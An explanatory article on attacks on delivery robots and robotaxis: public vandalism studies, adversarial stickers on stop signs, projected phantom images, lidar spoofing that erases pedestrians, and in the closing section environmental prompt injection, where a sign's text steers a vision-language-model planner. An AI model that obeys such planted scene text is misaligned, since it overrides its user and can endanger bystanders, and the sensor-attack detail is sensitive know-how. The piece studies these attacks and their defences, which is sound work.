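People were destroying robots in public well before robots started delivering food. In 2015 a hitchhiking robot called hitchBOT set out across the United States after trips through Canada, Germany and the Netherlands. It got as far as Philadelphia, where somebody tore off its head and arms.

Two years later an animal shelter in San Francisco tried the K5, a security robot made by Knightscope. The Bold Italic reported that people vandalised it repeatedly, once smearing barbecue sauce over its sensors, and that the shelter stopped using it.

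People have damaged robotaxis more severely. During Lunar New Year celebrations in San Francisco's Chinatown in February 2024, a crowd smashed an empty Waymo and somebody threw a lit firework inside, which burned the car out. In June 2025, people set fire to five more Waymos in Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids. Such fires are much rarer than kicks, but each one destroys a car worth far more than a delivery robot.

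### The children of the Osaka shopping mall

In 2015, Dražen Brščić and three colleagues published one of the most detailed studies of robot abuse. IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System* describes how the team sent a remotely operated robot, Robovie 2, around a shopping mall in Osaka, Japan. If somebody stood in its way, Robovie politely asked them to step aside. If they refused, it left in the opposite direction.

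Children often refused, especially in groups with no adult nearby. They blocked the robot on purpose and called it names (one child said "idiot" eight times), and some went on to hit and kick it. A couple of times, a child hit it on the head with a bottle.

The team used these observations to build a planner that moves the robot away before an attack begins. It works roughly like this:

1. The robot checks the heights of the people around it, with 1.4 metres as the dividing line between probable children and probable adults.
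2. It notes how long people have been interacting with it and how crowded the area is.
3. A statistical model of the abuse seen in the mall turns this information into a probability that abuse will follow. In the mall, abuse happened mainly when children were in groups and no adults were near.
4. A simulator of pedestrian movement helps the robot estimate the danger ahead of time.
5. If the danger is high, the robot changes course towards a taller person or a busier area, where an adult may step in.

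The researchers then tried the planner in the real mall and reported that it reduced abuse.

The planner would be harder to use on a delivery route, because a detour towards a crowd makes the food late and puts the robot in more people's way. Its 1.4-metre cutoff between children and adults will also misclassify some people, including many wheelchair users and tall twelve-year-olds. Treating adults as protectors is reasonable in a shopping mall in the daytime, but in Philadelphia and Los Angeles adults often did the kicking, so a robot that heads for the nearest tall person late at night could be approaching its attacker.

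Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues asked children at the same mall why they had abused the robot. Over 13 days, they obtained valid interviews from 23 children, all of whom had committed serious abuse that included physical contact. Seventeen (74%) called the robot human-like, and three (13%) called it machine-like. Half believed their behaviour was stressful or painful for the robot. Most said they had wanted to see how it would react or had simply enjoyed themselves.

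So these children hit Robovie even though they didn't see it as a lifeless object. A robot that speaks and backs away is probably more fun to torment than an object that doesn't react. But the researchers interviewed only children who had abused the robot, so we can't tell from the results whether children who left it alone saw it differently.

### Curiosity, rewards and bad character

Some adults are curious in much the same way. An engineering student told the Daily Bruin that in less than an hour on the Berkeley campus he had seen a cyclist ram a robot to find out what would happen. *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces* (2025) describes people waving and whistling at robotic rubbish bins and holding out rubbish to them. Some covered a camera to see how the robot would respond. This could look like sabotage to an operator, but these people were mostly trying to work out what the machine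 could do.

Lindsay Ouellette, a psychologist at Temple University in Philadelphia, ran four experiments on violence towards delivery robots for her doctoral dissertation. She compared moral violence, in which the attacker thinks the robot deserves a kick because it has malfunctioned or got in the way, with instrumental violence, in which the attacker kicks it to gain something, in this case $100. Ouellette expected the malfunction to matter more than the money, but told Billy Penn, a Philadelphia news site, that "instrumental violence reigns supreme". She also found that telling people about robots displacing workers did not change how willing they were to harm one.

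This evidence is useful but limited. An offer of $100 may also suggest that the kick is allowed, which would make people more willing regardless of the money. Reading about lost jobs is also a weak substitute for losing one.

Nobody is known to have paid the attackers in Sacramento or Philadelphia, but attention can also be a reward. The Sacramento men got 2.5 million views, and accounts linked to an influencer collective called Sigil Kult posted clips of an attack on a Coco robot in Los Angeles. Attackers occasionally have a more direct instrumental motive. Knightscope said an intruder fleeing a healthcare centre deliberately ran over one of its security robots, according to Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy*.

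Another explanation is that people who abuse robots are abusive in general. *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality* (2018) found that people who were more verbally abusive towards robots also tended to be more antisocial in general. It also cites earlier work in which abuse made up between 10% and more than 40% of what people said to artificial agents. But this research concerns insults, which take no effort and carry almost no risk, so it may not be much help in predicting who will kick a $10,000 machine in front of witnesses.

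Ouellette's adviser, Donald Hantula, offered a plainer explanation that deserves more attention. He told Billy Penn that there is always some vandalism, and that delivery robots are "the new cool thing on the block". The same people might otherwise have damaged bus stops and street signs. If he's right, a city's rate of robot vandalism should roughly follow its overall vandalism rate. Nobody can check this properly because operators don't publish their counts.

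### Is some of it political?

*Robot Vandalism* (2026), a paper from the main academic conference on human-robot interaction, criticizes researchers in the field for usually treating these attacks as senseless or immoral, which leads them to look for fixes in the robot's design or in educating the public. The paper uses sociological theories of vandalism to argue that some attacks are ideological or political. They may be expressive, meant to make a statement, or strategic, meant to achieve something. Its three cases are the burned Waymos in Los Angeles, the K5 in San Francisco and hitchBOT.

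The argument is strongest for Los Angeles, where people burned the cars during a political protest, though some of them may have cared more about the spectacle. The K5 fits the strategic version quite well because the shelter did give up its robot. hitchBOT is harder to explain this way because it didn't take anyone's job or patrol the streets. Three famous cases also can't show how many ordinary kicks have a political motive. The paper claims only that some vandalism does, and the words on the Sheffield robots are hard to interpret as anything but political.

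The explanations make different predictions, but nobody has the data to test them. Attacks driven by curiosity should become less common as robots become familiar. Political attacks should target particular companies, and rise and fall with what those companies do. The evidence from Berkeley is mixed. The Daily Bruin reported in 2018 that people had grown more accepting as they got used to the robots. More than a year later, The Bold Italic reported that it was still common to see one trapped or tipped over, so novelty can't be the whole explanation there.

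Kate Darling, a robot ethicist at MIT, told The Bold Italic that people instinctively respond to things that move and have faces as if they were alive. Because people also know that a robot feels nothing, some may enjoy taking out their aggression on it. But she thought the Bay Area's resentment of the technology industry and of gentrification might be closer to the root of the problem.

Kiwibot paid the workers in Colombia who supervised its robots less than $2 an hour, and Berkeley's student government passed a bill condemning it. Others worried about delivery jobs, blocked pavements and cameras. In 2019 a man who said he was sick of the robots stole one and put it in the boot of his car (Berkeleyside, 2019).

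### What people on the pavement complain about

Some people object to how the robots behave rather than to technology in general. When a food company's robot meets a pedestrian on a narrow pavement, one of them has to give way, and the pedestrian never agreed to share the pavement with robots.

In September 2025 a video from West Hollywood showed a Serve robot getting in the way of Mark Chaney, a therapist with cerebral palsy who was going home in pain after a medical procedure. Dave and Chuck the Freak's *Food Delivery Robot Goes Rogue In California* (2025) relays a local television report and describes repeated collisions. Serve denied that the robot had reversed, and said the robot had been trying to adjust its path while Chaney adjusted his.

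Two people who meet in a corridor sometimes both step the same way as they try to pass, and most of them laugh it off. But every extra manoeuvre is harder for somebody who is disabled and in pain. A robot that stopped at the edge of the pavement and waited would spare that person the trouble, though its delivery would be slower.

Others say that robots have hurt them. A woman in Philadelphia reported that one ran over her foot and scratched her leg. *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, July 2026) describes a lawsuit by a woman who says that a robot struck her repeatedly, and a New Jersey cyclist's plan to sue over another collision. Courts have yet to decide whether these accounts are accurate, but people form opinions of the robots in the meantime.

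Privacy is another grievance. Two Chicago customers have accused Coco and Serve of scanning faces and hands without consent during deliveries, according to KFBK News Radio's *Delivery Robots Allegedly Scan Customers And Collect Biometric Data, Lawsuits Claim* (2026). A passer-by in Philadelphia called the robots there "police surveillance bots". The Philadelphia Inquirer found no proof that they worked with the local police, but noted that other companies had given footage from similar robots to police. *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces* describes a violent encounter with a robotic bin and suggests, based on the attacker's words, that he associated the robots with surveillance.

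Some people with a grievance block robots without damaging them. Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor in Philadelphia, regularly stood in front of delivery robots until police arrested her in October. Sottile (2026), in *This retired professor was arrested for blocking a delivery robot*, reports that she intends to do it again, which suggests that she isn't acting out of curiosity or boredom.

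Grievance alone can't explain the kicking. In a Quinnipiac poll cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer, 80% of Americans said they had concerns about AI, but hardly any of them attack robots. Most attackers probably need something more, such as alcohol, an audience or a low chance of getting caught. Grievance may affect which target they choose and whether onlookers object.

### Do faces and pleas protect robots?

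Many companies hope people will go easier on a robot they like. Kiwibots had screens for faces and flashed heart-shaped eyes at passers-by. Chávez said the company designed them this way to help people feel comfortable. Serve's Ali Kashani told Business Insider that after a product manager put googly eyes on an early robot, drivers pulled over to ask whether they could buy one.

People seem to like the faces, but it's much less clear that the faces prevent attacks. Kiwibots had them, yet were vandalized at the highest rate that any of these companies has disclosed. The Osaka children hit Robovie even though they saw it as human-like. In her dissertation, Ouellette found that people were about as willing to harm a robot with human design features as one without them.

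Describing a robot as less than human may still make people more aggressive towards it. In *From Fiction to Friction*, a conference talk on two of her experiments, Ouellette (2025) reported more aggression towards robots that she had framed in dehumanising terms. If both results hold, giving a robot a face doesn't protect it, but people attack it more readily when they feel contempt for it. Hantula advises designers to "let them be rectangles on wheels".

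A face might still help by winning over onlookers. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, showed 201 people one of three videos of about 35 seconds. In one, a person tore the legs off a spider-like robot. In the others, people kicked and shoved either a simple two-legged robot or a full humanoid. Viewers then rated their feelings, while software read their facial expressions through a webcam.

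| Average response | Spider | Two-legged | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated anger | 3.04 | 4.19 | 4.12 |
| Self-rated guilt | 2.70 | 3.46 | 3.15 |
| Brief angry expressions | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.06 |

Viewers also found the two-legged robot the creepiest. This matches the "uncanny valley", the idea that nearly human things disturb people more than obvious machines or convincing human likenesses do. Yang and colleagues conclude that creepiness may strengthen the urge to protect a robot.

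That conclusion is shakier than the finding about anger. It depends heavily on the webcam data, since self-rated anger was practically the same for both two-legged machines. The paper's text also reports more guilt for the humanoid than for the spider, but the difference in its table is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A bigger problem is that the videos showed different kinds of abuse. Several viewers took pulling the legs off a machine for an engineering test, whereas kicking a machine that keeps getting knocked down looks like bullying, whatever its shape.

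Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, divided what appear to be the same viewers into two groups by moral outlook. The first put more weight on care and fairness, and the second, more traditional group on loyalty, authority and purity. In both groups, people who had watched the spider mostly talked about property. Those who had watched the two-legged machines were more likely to condemn the attackers, and one asked whether somebody who bullies a machine would also bully a child. Even in the more traditional group, about 40% of those who had watched the two-legged machines favoured some legal protection for robots.

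A delivery robot is a box on wheels, so it probably gets less sympathy than a humanoid, though blinking eyes may make people more sympathetic. Neither paper tested a delivery robot or measured whether an angry viewer would tell an attacker in person to stop.

Only some people stop mistreating a robot when it pleads with them. In *Too good to be true* (2024), a small humanoid called Nao offered things to members of the public. Several of them stole from it or handled it roughly, which nobody did to the human in the same experiment. When Nao asked them to stop, some did, but others laughed and carried on, sometimes until an experimenter had to intervene. The paper suggests that pleading can even encourage abuse if people find it funny, and the 2018 study of verbal abuse notes that people are generally unmoved by a robot's appeals for sympathy.

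*Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse* (2024) proposes that the robot should instead show anger at the first child's first attempt at abuse, because abuse is very difficult to stop once a group of children has joined in. Responding early makes sense, but if children hit robots to see what will happen, an angry response could entertain them and encourage more hitting.

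Taking the entertainment away looks more promising. One research prototype reacts to abuse by pulling its head and limbs into a shell and not responding to anyone for a while. When it hid for a suitable length of time, children abused it less without losing interest in it. A delivery robot could similarly blank its face and go silent when somebody kicks it. That would be easy to try, but it wouldn't deter someone who only wants to see the robot fall over.

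### Alarms, cameras, onlookers and outreach

Coco's operations manager told Semafor that the alarm on the company's robots "tends to deter tampering", though he gave no figure. An alarm could scare off someone trying to open the lid, but a group filming a stunt might welcome the noise.

Cameras deter at least some people. An essayist in The Bold Italic lists the robots' cameras among the reasons for never having kicked one. But cameras have little effect on people who post their own videos, and as with robotaxis, they are a weak deterrent if nobody acts on the footage. Serve usually doesn't try to identify attackers, and the Philadelphia police chose not to investigate the two incidents in March.

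Tracking seems to work better against theft. When the man in Berkeley stole a Kiwibot, police followed its GPS signal to the apartment complex where he had parked. They then had the robot moved by remote control and heard it inside the boot. Starship and Coco say they have never lost a delivery robot, perhaps because the robots transmit their location.

Onlookers sometimes help robots without prompting. In Philadelphia, a group of schoolchildren surrounded a robot and shouted "clanker" (a term of abuse for robots, borrowed from *Star Wars*) until an adult shooed them away. The Osaka planner tries to arrange this kind of help. Intervening doesn't always stop grown men, however. The Business Times reports that Jag Gonzalez set a fallen robot back on its wheels in Los Angeles and found a man kicking it three hours later. Gonzalez tried to stop him, but the man told the robot "You suck" and kicked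 it again.

Serve's robots can now ask pedestrians to press the button at a crossing. People's willingness to do this suggests that a robot could also ask a passer-by to stand it upright. But operators shouldn't design robots that invite strangers to confront an attacker, because the attacker might turn on the stranger, and a robot isn't worth that risk.

Chávez worked hard to win Berkeley over. He put his phone number on the robots and once met with high-school skateboarders who kept harassing them. He said people would "feel ashamed to do any harm" if the company explained why the robots mattered. He may have been right about the skateboarders, but Kiwibot never published counts from before and after this outreach, and the 2% figure dates from when it was well under way.

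Serve has focused on building robots that survive abuse. Kashani said that they are "built to handle being kicked over", and both Serve and Coco told Semafor that abuse isn't a notable cost. Toughness doesn't discourage anybody, but it lowers the cost of each kick and makes videos of the attacks less entertaining, because the robot rolls away unharmed.

Operators could also adjust the robots to get in people's way less, as Ouellette recommends, although her own results suggest that annoyance is a weaker motive than reward. A company with a few hundred robots could test whether this reduces kicking. It could program half of the robots in one district to pull over and wait whenever a pedestrian approaches, leave the other half unchanged, and count how often people kick each kind.

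## Stickers, patches and false images that mislead sensors

Bystanders can also try to make a machine perceive something false, whereas a robot that someone has kicked or stopped with a traffic cone has usually perceived the scene correctly. Researchers have made software read a stop sign as a speed limit sign, made a Tesla brake for a projected image, and erased a pedestrian from a lidar scan. On public streets, people have tried much simpler tricks, such as wearing a picture of a stop sign.

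### How an adversarial patch works

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern or sticker that someone has computed to make an image-recognition model misread what it sees. To a person it may look like graffiti or abstract art. Its designer searches for the pattern that makes the model as wrong as possible on average, over all the conditions in which a camera might see it:

*p̂* = arg max E[ *L*( *f*( *A*(*p*, *x*, *t*) ), *y* ) ]

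Here *p* is a candidate pattern and *p̂* is the best one. *x* is a picture of a scene, and *t* is a set of viewing conditions (angle, distance and lighting). *A* pastes the pattern into the scene as it would look under those conditions. *f* is the model, *y* is the correct answer, and *L* is the loss, which grows as the model's answer gets further from *y*. E is the average over many scenes and conditions, and "arg max" selects the *p* that makes this average largest.

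The averaging makes the pattern useful outside a computer, because a pattern tuned to one photograph would probably fail once the car had moved forward a few metres.

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, used a version of this objective to produce one particular wrong answer. They photographed a banana on a table, and a standard image classifier labelled it a banana with 97% confidence. When they put a printed sticker beside the banana, the classifier labelled the image a toaster with 99% confidence. Pasting in a picture of a real toaster worked much less well.

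Brown and colleagues suggest that this happens because a classifier must give a whole picture one label, so it learns to detect the most striking object. The patch affects the model's output more strongly than any real toaster would. Software that labels every object separately should be harder to fool, and they expected it to report a toaster and still label the banana correctly. On a road, a patch on a wall might therefore make such software report an object that isn't there, but an attacker who wants to hide a stop sign would normally have to tamper with the sign itself.

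A patch is easiest to compute with access to the model's internals, which show how each change to the pattern affects the model's error. Robotaxi companies don't publish theirs, so an outsider has to compute the pattern on a substitute model and hope it also works on the real one. The toaster patch worked on a third-party phone app only when it filled a significant part of the picture.

### Stickers on stop signs

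In the best-known road experiment, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and tested it on two sign classifiers they had built (*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, 2017).

The researchers photographed the sign in the laboratory from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. One classifier labelled it "Speed Limit 45" every time. They then filmed the sign with a smartphone from a car approaching at up to 20 mph and checked every tenth frame. The classifier gave the same wrong answer in 84.8% of those frames. The other classifier misread a sign with similar stickers as a different speed limit in 80% of the stationary tests and 87.5% of the frames from the car. A design that imitated ordinary graffiti was less effective, succeeding in about 67% of the laboratory tests.

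These figures are high, but the set-up favoured the attack. The team had full access to the classifiers, and no car acted on their output. The team also cropped each picture by hand so that the sign filled it. With rougher automatic cropping, the share of pictures that produced the intended wrong label fell to about 70% for one classifier and 60% for the other.

Cropping matters because a car has to find the sign in a wide view of the street before reading it. Software that does both is called a detector. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), a reply to the team's work, reached the conclusion in its title using the team's own data. Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version of their method did fool a detector.

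*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) described altered speed-limit signs that consistently misled a commercial car's sign reader in real driving. The attack did not require access to the car's model. This showed that such attacks can work outside research software, but not how many other cars would make the same mistake.

### Tests on four production cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four recent car models from popular brands. They label the cars C1 to C4 and don't say which result belongs to which model. All four use a camera to recognise signs and show them to the driver.

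The team rebuilt three published attacks meant to hide a sign, including one from Eykholt's group, and computed each on two public models. They stuck the results on stop signs and 25 mph signs on the roof of a car park and drove past at 5 mph, three times for each combination. The team counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

| Car and function | Attacks that hid the sign | Car remembered a sign that had been gone for 60 seconds |
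|---|---|---|
| C1, stop sign | 0 of 6 | No |
| C2, stop sign | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| C2, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C3, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C4, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Only two of the 30 combinations worked, a success rate of 6.7%. The attacks had averaged 51.6% in their original tests on research models that hadn't been used to compute the patterns. But both attacks that worked did so all three times they were tried, and they disabled a safety function in a car that anyone can buy.

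The published figures were also a poor guide to which attacks would work. The method from Eykholt's group had the lowest transfer rate on research models, 18.9%, but produced one of the two successes. The attack with the highest rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, although its inventors had reported fooling a commercial vehicle with it.

Memory may be part of the explanation. Many systems track an object for up to about three seconds so that they don't lose it after one bad frame. Wang and colleagues found that some cars retained signs for longer. They showed each stationary car a sign for one to three seconds, removed it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the cars still responded as if the sign were there.

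This makes signs harder to hide and easier to fake. Suppose a car has *m* separate chances to recognise a sign as it approaches, and an attack succeeds on each with probability *s*. To hide a real sign, the attack must succeed every time, which has probability *s*ᵐ. To make a false sign appear, it must succeed at least once, which has probability 1 − (1 − *s*)ᵐ. If *s* is 50% and the car gets five chances, the hiding attack works about 3% of the time and the false sign about 97%.

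When the team applied this reasoning to the Eykholt group's attack, its success rate fell from 57% to 6.6%, even when the attacker had full access to the model. The lower figure is probably too low, because the formula treats the chances as independent. A sticker that fools the software at 20 metres will often fool it at 19 as well, and the results of the road tests were all or nothing.

Memory also can't explain every failed attack. C1 resisted all six without it, and the only car to miss a sign, C2, had it. The companies' models may differ too much from the public ones the team used to compute the patterns. Maps can't have helped the cars, because no map lists signs that researchers have just put up on a car-park roof. A robotaxi that checks its cameras against a map and other sensors would have more protection than these cars, but no comparable test has shown how much.

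### Projected images and false laser echoes

False images can be projected as well as printed. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues showed projected or briefly displayed images to two driver-assistance systems, a Tesla Model X and a Mobileye 630. Both treated the images as real objects. According to Vumetric's *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* (2020), the Tesla reliably reacted to an image that lasted 0.42 seconds, and the Mobileye needed only an eighth of a second.

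The researchers hid a road sign in an advertisement on a digital billboard, and the Tesla's Autopilot suddenly stopped the car. An earlier version of the work, also called *Phantom of the ADAS*, reports that phantom images triggered the brakes and made a car steer into the oncoming lane. These results are consistent with the idea that a false sign has to fool a car only briefly if the car remembers what it detects.

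Lidar would reveal that a projected pedestrian isn't real, but a second laser can fool it. Lidar measures distance by timing how long its own laser pulses take to return, and the second laser sends it false echoes. This attack, called spoofing, can add objects to the scan or drown out the echoes from real ones.

Crude versions of the attack fail. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) blindly replayed false echoes to a lidar and fed the results to Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software. The software never registered an obstacle, because a real car reflects many more points over a wider angle than the false echoes produced. An attacker who controls where each false point appears is more dangerous. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) examines a phantom vehicle placed this way 5 to 8 metres ahead, which makes a fast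 car brake hard in Baidu's simulator.

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tried the attack on a private test road in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, also presented at NDSS in 2025. They aimed a roadside laser at a car approaching at 60 km/h to erase a pedestrian from its lidar data. The detection software missed the pedestrian in at least 96% of cases until the car was 20 metres away, which is roughly the braking distance at 60 km/h, excluding reaction time.

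They then attacked a vehicle driven by Autoware, an open-source driving system. The vehicle stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car when there was no interference, but drove into the car when the laser was on. In another test, the vehicle stopped for a wall that didn't exist and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted.

This is stronger evidence than a misread photograph, because the vehicle acted on the false data. But the vehicle reached no more than 5 km/h in the collision test, relied on an older type of lidar to detect obstacles, and had no second kind of sensor to check the lidar against. Nobody has publicly shown the same crash with a commercial robotaxi.

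Attackers can also mislead robots that navigate by lidar. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports the first real-world attack on such a robot's estimate of its own position during a long journey. A delivery robot that is wrong about its position might detect every pedestrian correctly and still head for the wrong place.

### Patches against newer driving software

Traffic-sign attacks depend on software that identifies a sign and then applies a rule. In an end-to-end network, a patch can directly influence the car's path or steering.

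*Beyond Crash* (February 2026) tested this on a physical vehicle programmed to drive straight ahead. The researchers showed it a sequence of patches for left, straight and right, and its steering followed the whole sequence in both environments they tried. The patches were on a phone screen, so the result doesn't establish that the method would work on a full-sized car from across a street.

*Off the Rails* (June 2026) attacked four driving models in simulation. On one recorded drive, a patch designed to cause collisions succeeded against all four. A random texture of the same kind caused no extra collisions but still scored 100% against one model on the study's measure of success, so the patch's success is less impressive than it sounds.

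The patch had little effect on one of the four models when the researchers averaged the results over many drives. That model's driving score fell by at most 3.3%, and its collision rate stayed at or below 3.7%. The researchers warn against calling the model robust, because it did badly when they altered the camera image digitally instead of placing a patch in the scene. But a bystander can't alter the camera image, so for that model, the average over many drives is probably a better guide to what a bystander could do with a printed patch than the patch's success on a single drive.

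### A real sign in the wrong place

Jason Carr, who makes videos about electric bikes in Arizona, tricked passing Waymos by standing near them in a T-shirt with a picture of a stop sign, which required no computation. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024) records no actual harm.

Carscoops describes three rounds of testing. Carr first stepped out from behind parked cars and revealed the shirt, and the Waymo stopped. Viewers objected that the car might have stopped for a pedestrian about to walk into the road. He tried again from the pavement, and the car still stopped. At night the results were inconsistent, perhaps because a T-shirt reflects much less light than a real sign.

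According to CarExpert's *How a t-shirt stopped this autonomous car in its tracks*, the car set off again when Carr hid the shirt or walked away. This suggests the car was responding to the shirt, since hiding it should have made no difference if the car had only been reacting to a man beside the road. However, Carr didn't publish a count of his attempts, and because he edits his own videos, he may have left out the failures.

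Carr thinks the car mistook him for a construction worker holding a stop sign, and the way it waited supports his explanation. Drivers stop at a fixed stop sign and go once the way is clear, but when a worker is holding the sign, they wait until it is taken away. Waymo didn't immediately respond to Carscoops' questions.

On that reading, the software made a reasonable mistake. As with a lone cone, the car should stop even if most people holding such signs are joking, because ignoring a real worker's sign is far worse than stopping for a joke. A T-shirt is a weaker signal than a board on a pole, but software that ignored every stop sign attached to a person would be dangerous at roadworks.

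A worker's sign may also leave a car stuck. Futurism describes a video in which a Waymo stopped and would not turn left while a construction worker gave it hand signals and pointed a stop sign at it. The video doesn't show whether the sign was the cause.

### Has anybody used a computed patch in public?

None of the attacks on robotaxis and delivery robots described so far involved a computed pattern. The nearest documented case involved a surveillance camera. In August 2026 the security specialist Bill Swearingen presented a project for defeating camera software at the hacker conference Def Con. He and the media company Donut Media had covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of his patterns and driven it past a live camera made by Flock, whose products track vehicles for the police. Bitdefender reports that the camera recorded the car but its detection software logged nothing.

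The Decoder's *YouTuber draws attention to AI-powered mass vehicle surveillance in the U.S* describes a similar project that adds computed noise to number plates. People can still read the plates, but recognition software misreads or misses them.

The lack of known cases involving robots is only moderate evidence that nobody has tried. A failed attempt would leave no trace, and if a sticker did make a car miss a stop sign, the error would look much like an ordinary one unless an investigator examined the sign.

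Still, bystanders will probably use cones and kicks instead. Swearingen spent a year on his patterns and ran about 31 million tests, according to TechSpot. He could do this because he had 11 open-source detection programs to practise on. He told Fast Company Middle East that a pattern that beats one model often fails against others. Somebody who wants to fool a Waymo has no copy of its software and would have to practise on passing cars, which would film the attempts. A cone needs no preparation, and the San Francisco activists begin the instructions in their video, quoted by Fortune (2023), by saying that cones are "everywhere".

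Opponents of Flock cameras use both methods. *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (Anderson, 2026) describes Brady O'Rourke of Crystal, Minnesota, who goes out a few times a week and holds a sign taped to a roof rake in front of a camera, which blocks its view whatever software it runs.

Most people who interfere with robotaxis want them to stop, and they can already do that easily, for example with a traffic cone. A computed patch would offer something new mainly to someone who wanted a car *not* to stop at a junction or for a pedestrian. Few protesters or pranksters want that, since it could kill someone. The people who might want it are more dangerous than those who use cones, so a low number of attempts isn't very reassuring.

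Attacks could also come to take less effort, because thousands of people can print a pattern that one person has computed, as Brown and colleagues pointed out in 2017. Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns private, but his crowdfunding campaign for printed clothing had raised more than $40,000 by the time Fast Company Middle East reported on it. The buyers want to avoid surveillance. If the patterns also worked on a robotaxi's cameras, the wearers would be harder to detect in traffic. TechSpot's account mentions no test against driving software. Lidar and radar should still detect the wearers.

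### What the defences gain and cost

Comparing sensors is the obvious defence, but a car needs a rule for what to do when they disagree. Suppose, using invented figures, that a camera, a lidar and a radar each independently miss a real pedestrian 1% of the time. The middle two columns give the chance that the car fails to brake.

| The car brakes when | All sensors working | Attacker has blinded the lidar | Sensors to fool for a needless stop |
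|---|---|---|---|
| Any sensor detects a person | 0.0001% | 0.01% | One |
| At least two do | 0.03% | 2% | Two |
| All three do | 3% | 100% | Three |

Braking when any one sensor detects a person is the safest rule for pedestrians, and a car that follows it is very unlikely to hit someone. It is also the easiest rule to exploit, because one projected image will stop the car. If all the sensors must agree, the car won't brake for the projection, but it also won't brake for a real pedestrian whom a laser has hidden from one sensor. Requiring two sensors to agree is a compromise, but if an attacker disables one sensor, the risk of missing a person rises almost 70-fold. Real sensors would do worse than this figure suggests because heavy rain, for example, can affect several at once.

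Sato and colleagues doubt that combining different types of sensor is enough at present, because driverless cars depend so heavily on lidar and every other type has known weaknesses too. Comparing sensors also can't confirm what is written on a sign, because only the cameras can read it.

Newer lidars have some built-in protection. Some vary the timing of their pulses at random, which defeats attacks that add a false object by synchronising with the scan. Others give their pulses a kind of fingerprint so that they can reject signals from other sources. Against two lidars with fingerprints, the standard erasing attack removed at most about 20% of the points. Sato's team then designed an attack that removed 96% of the points from one and all of them from the other, though it needed more demanding equipment and partial knowledge of the scan. Manufacturers could use more complicated fingerprints,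 but these take more laser power, which can shorten the lidar's range or endanger people's eyes.

An easier response is to detect the attack without trying to recover what it hides. An erasing laser leaves a distinctive scatter of random points, and Sato's team suggests that a car should slow down when it detects this pattern. Slowing down protects the pedestrian, but it also gives the attacker a reliable way to slow the car.

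Maps help with permanent signs. If the map shows a stop sign at a junction, the car can stop there even when stickers have disguised the sign, and a stop sign in the middle of a block is somewhat suspect. But a car that relies on the map could dismiss real signs that aren't on it, such as one a city put up that morning or one held by a worker. It would be safer to let the map add a stop than to let it cancel one. This would protect against attempts to hide a mapped sign, but not against Carr's T-shirt.

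Context checks test whether an object makes sense where it is. RSA Conference's *Securing Tesla and Mobileye from Split-Second Phantom Attacks* describes one that Nassi's team built against phantoms, which uses four neural networks to judge whether a detected object is authentic. Such checks must let genuine signs through as well as stop false ones. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) measured both for agents run by vision-language models, which can mistake a written sign for an order. Six existing defences rejected too many helpful signs. The team's own defence, which separates describing the scene from deciding what to do, kept more than 95% of the helpful signs and cut the success rate of misleading ones to about 3%.

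The strictest defence is certified robustness, a mathematical proof that no patch up to a stated size can change the model's output on a given image. *PatchCleanser* (2021) offers a defence of this kind that works with any image classifier. One approach is to cover different parts of the image in turn and compare the outputs. If a patch caused the original output, covering it will change the result.

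Masking adds computing time and reduces accuracy somewhat. If it takes 36 masks to cover every position (another invented figure), the model has to run 36 times on each frame from each of a Waymo's 13 cameras. A mask large enough to hide a patch can also hide a small, distant sign. The proof no longer holds if the attacker prints a bigger patch than the designers allowed for.

It would also have made no difference in Carr's case, because his shirt showed an ordinary stop sign and the software apparently recognised it. To drive on safely, the car would have needed some way to tell that he wasn't directing traffic.

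## Written commands that hijack robots run by language models

Some robots and driving systems now plan with a vision-language model, which can read text in a scene. If a bystander holds up a board with "turn left" written on it, the model may read the words correctly and steer left because of them. This is environmental prompt injection, in which a model treats text in a scene as an instruction. More accurate recognition should help against an adversarial patch, which makes software misread a scene, but it can make a written command more effective, because the command takes effect when the software reads it correctly.

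### How a sign joins the user's order

A vision-language model typically has three parts. A vision encoder turns the camera image into lists of numbers. A tokeniser does the same for the written task, after cutting it into fragments of words. A language model then takes all of this together and writes an answer. In simplified notation, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, describe it as

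*y* = *L*( *V*(*I*), *T*(*p*) )

Here *I* is the image and *p* is the written prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions and the user's order. *V* is the vision encoder, *T* the tokeniser and *L* the language model. The output *y* may be a single word such as "stop" or a list of steps, and ordinary control software turns it into movement.

Suppose a user sends a delivery robot to number 12, and a sign on the way directs pedestrians to cross to the other pavement. A conventional robot can follow the sign only if a programmer foresaw it. A vision-language model can work out what the sign requires, which is much of its appeal. But the model receives the sign and the user's order as parts of one sequence. It can often identify which words came from the picture, though nothing in the sequence shows who wrote them or whether the writer had any right to give orders. Developers can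 train the model to put the user first, which makes it less likely to obey a stranger's sign but does not rule it out.

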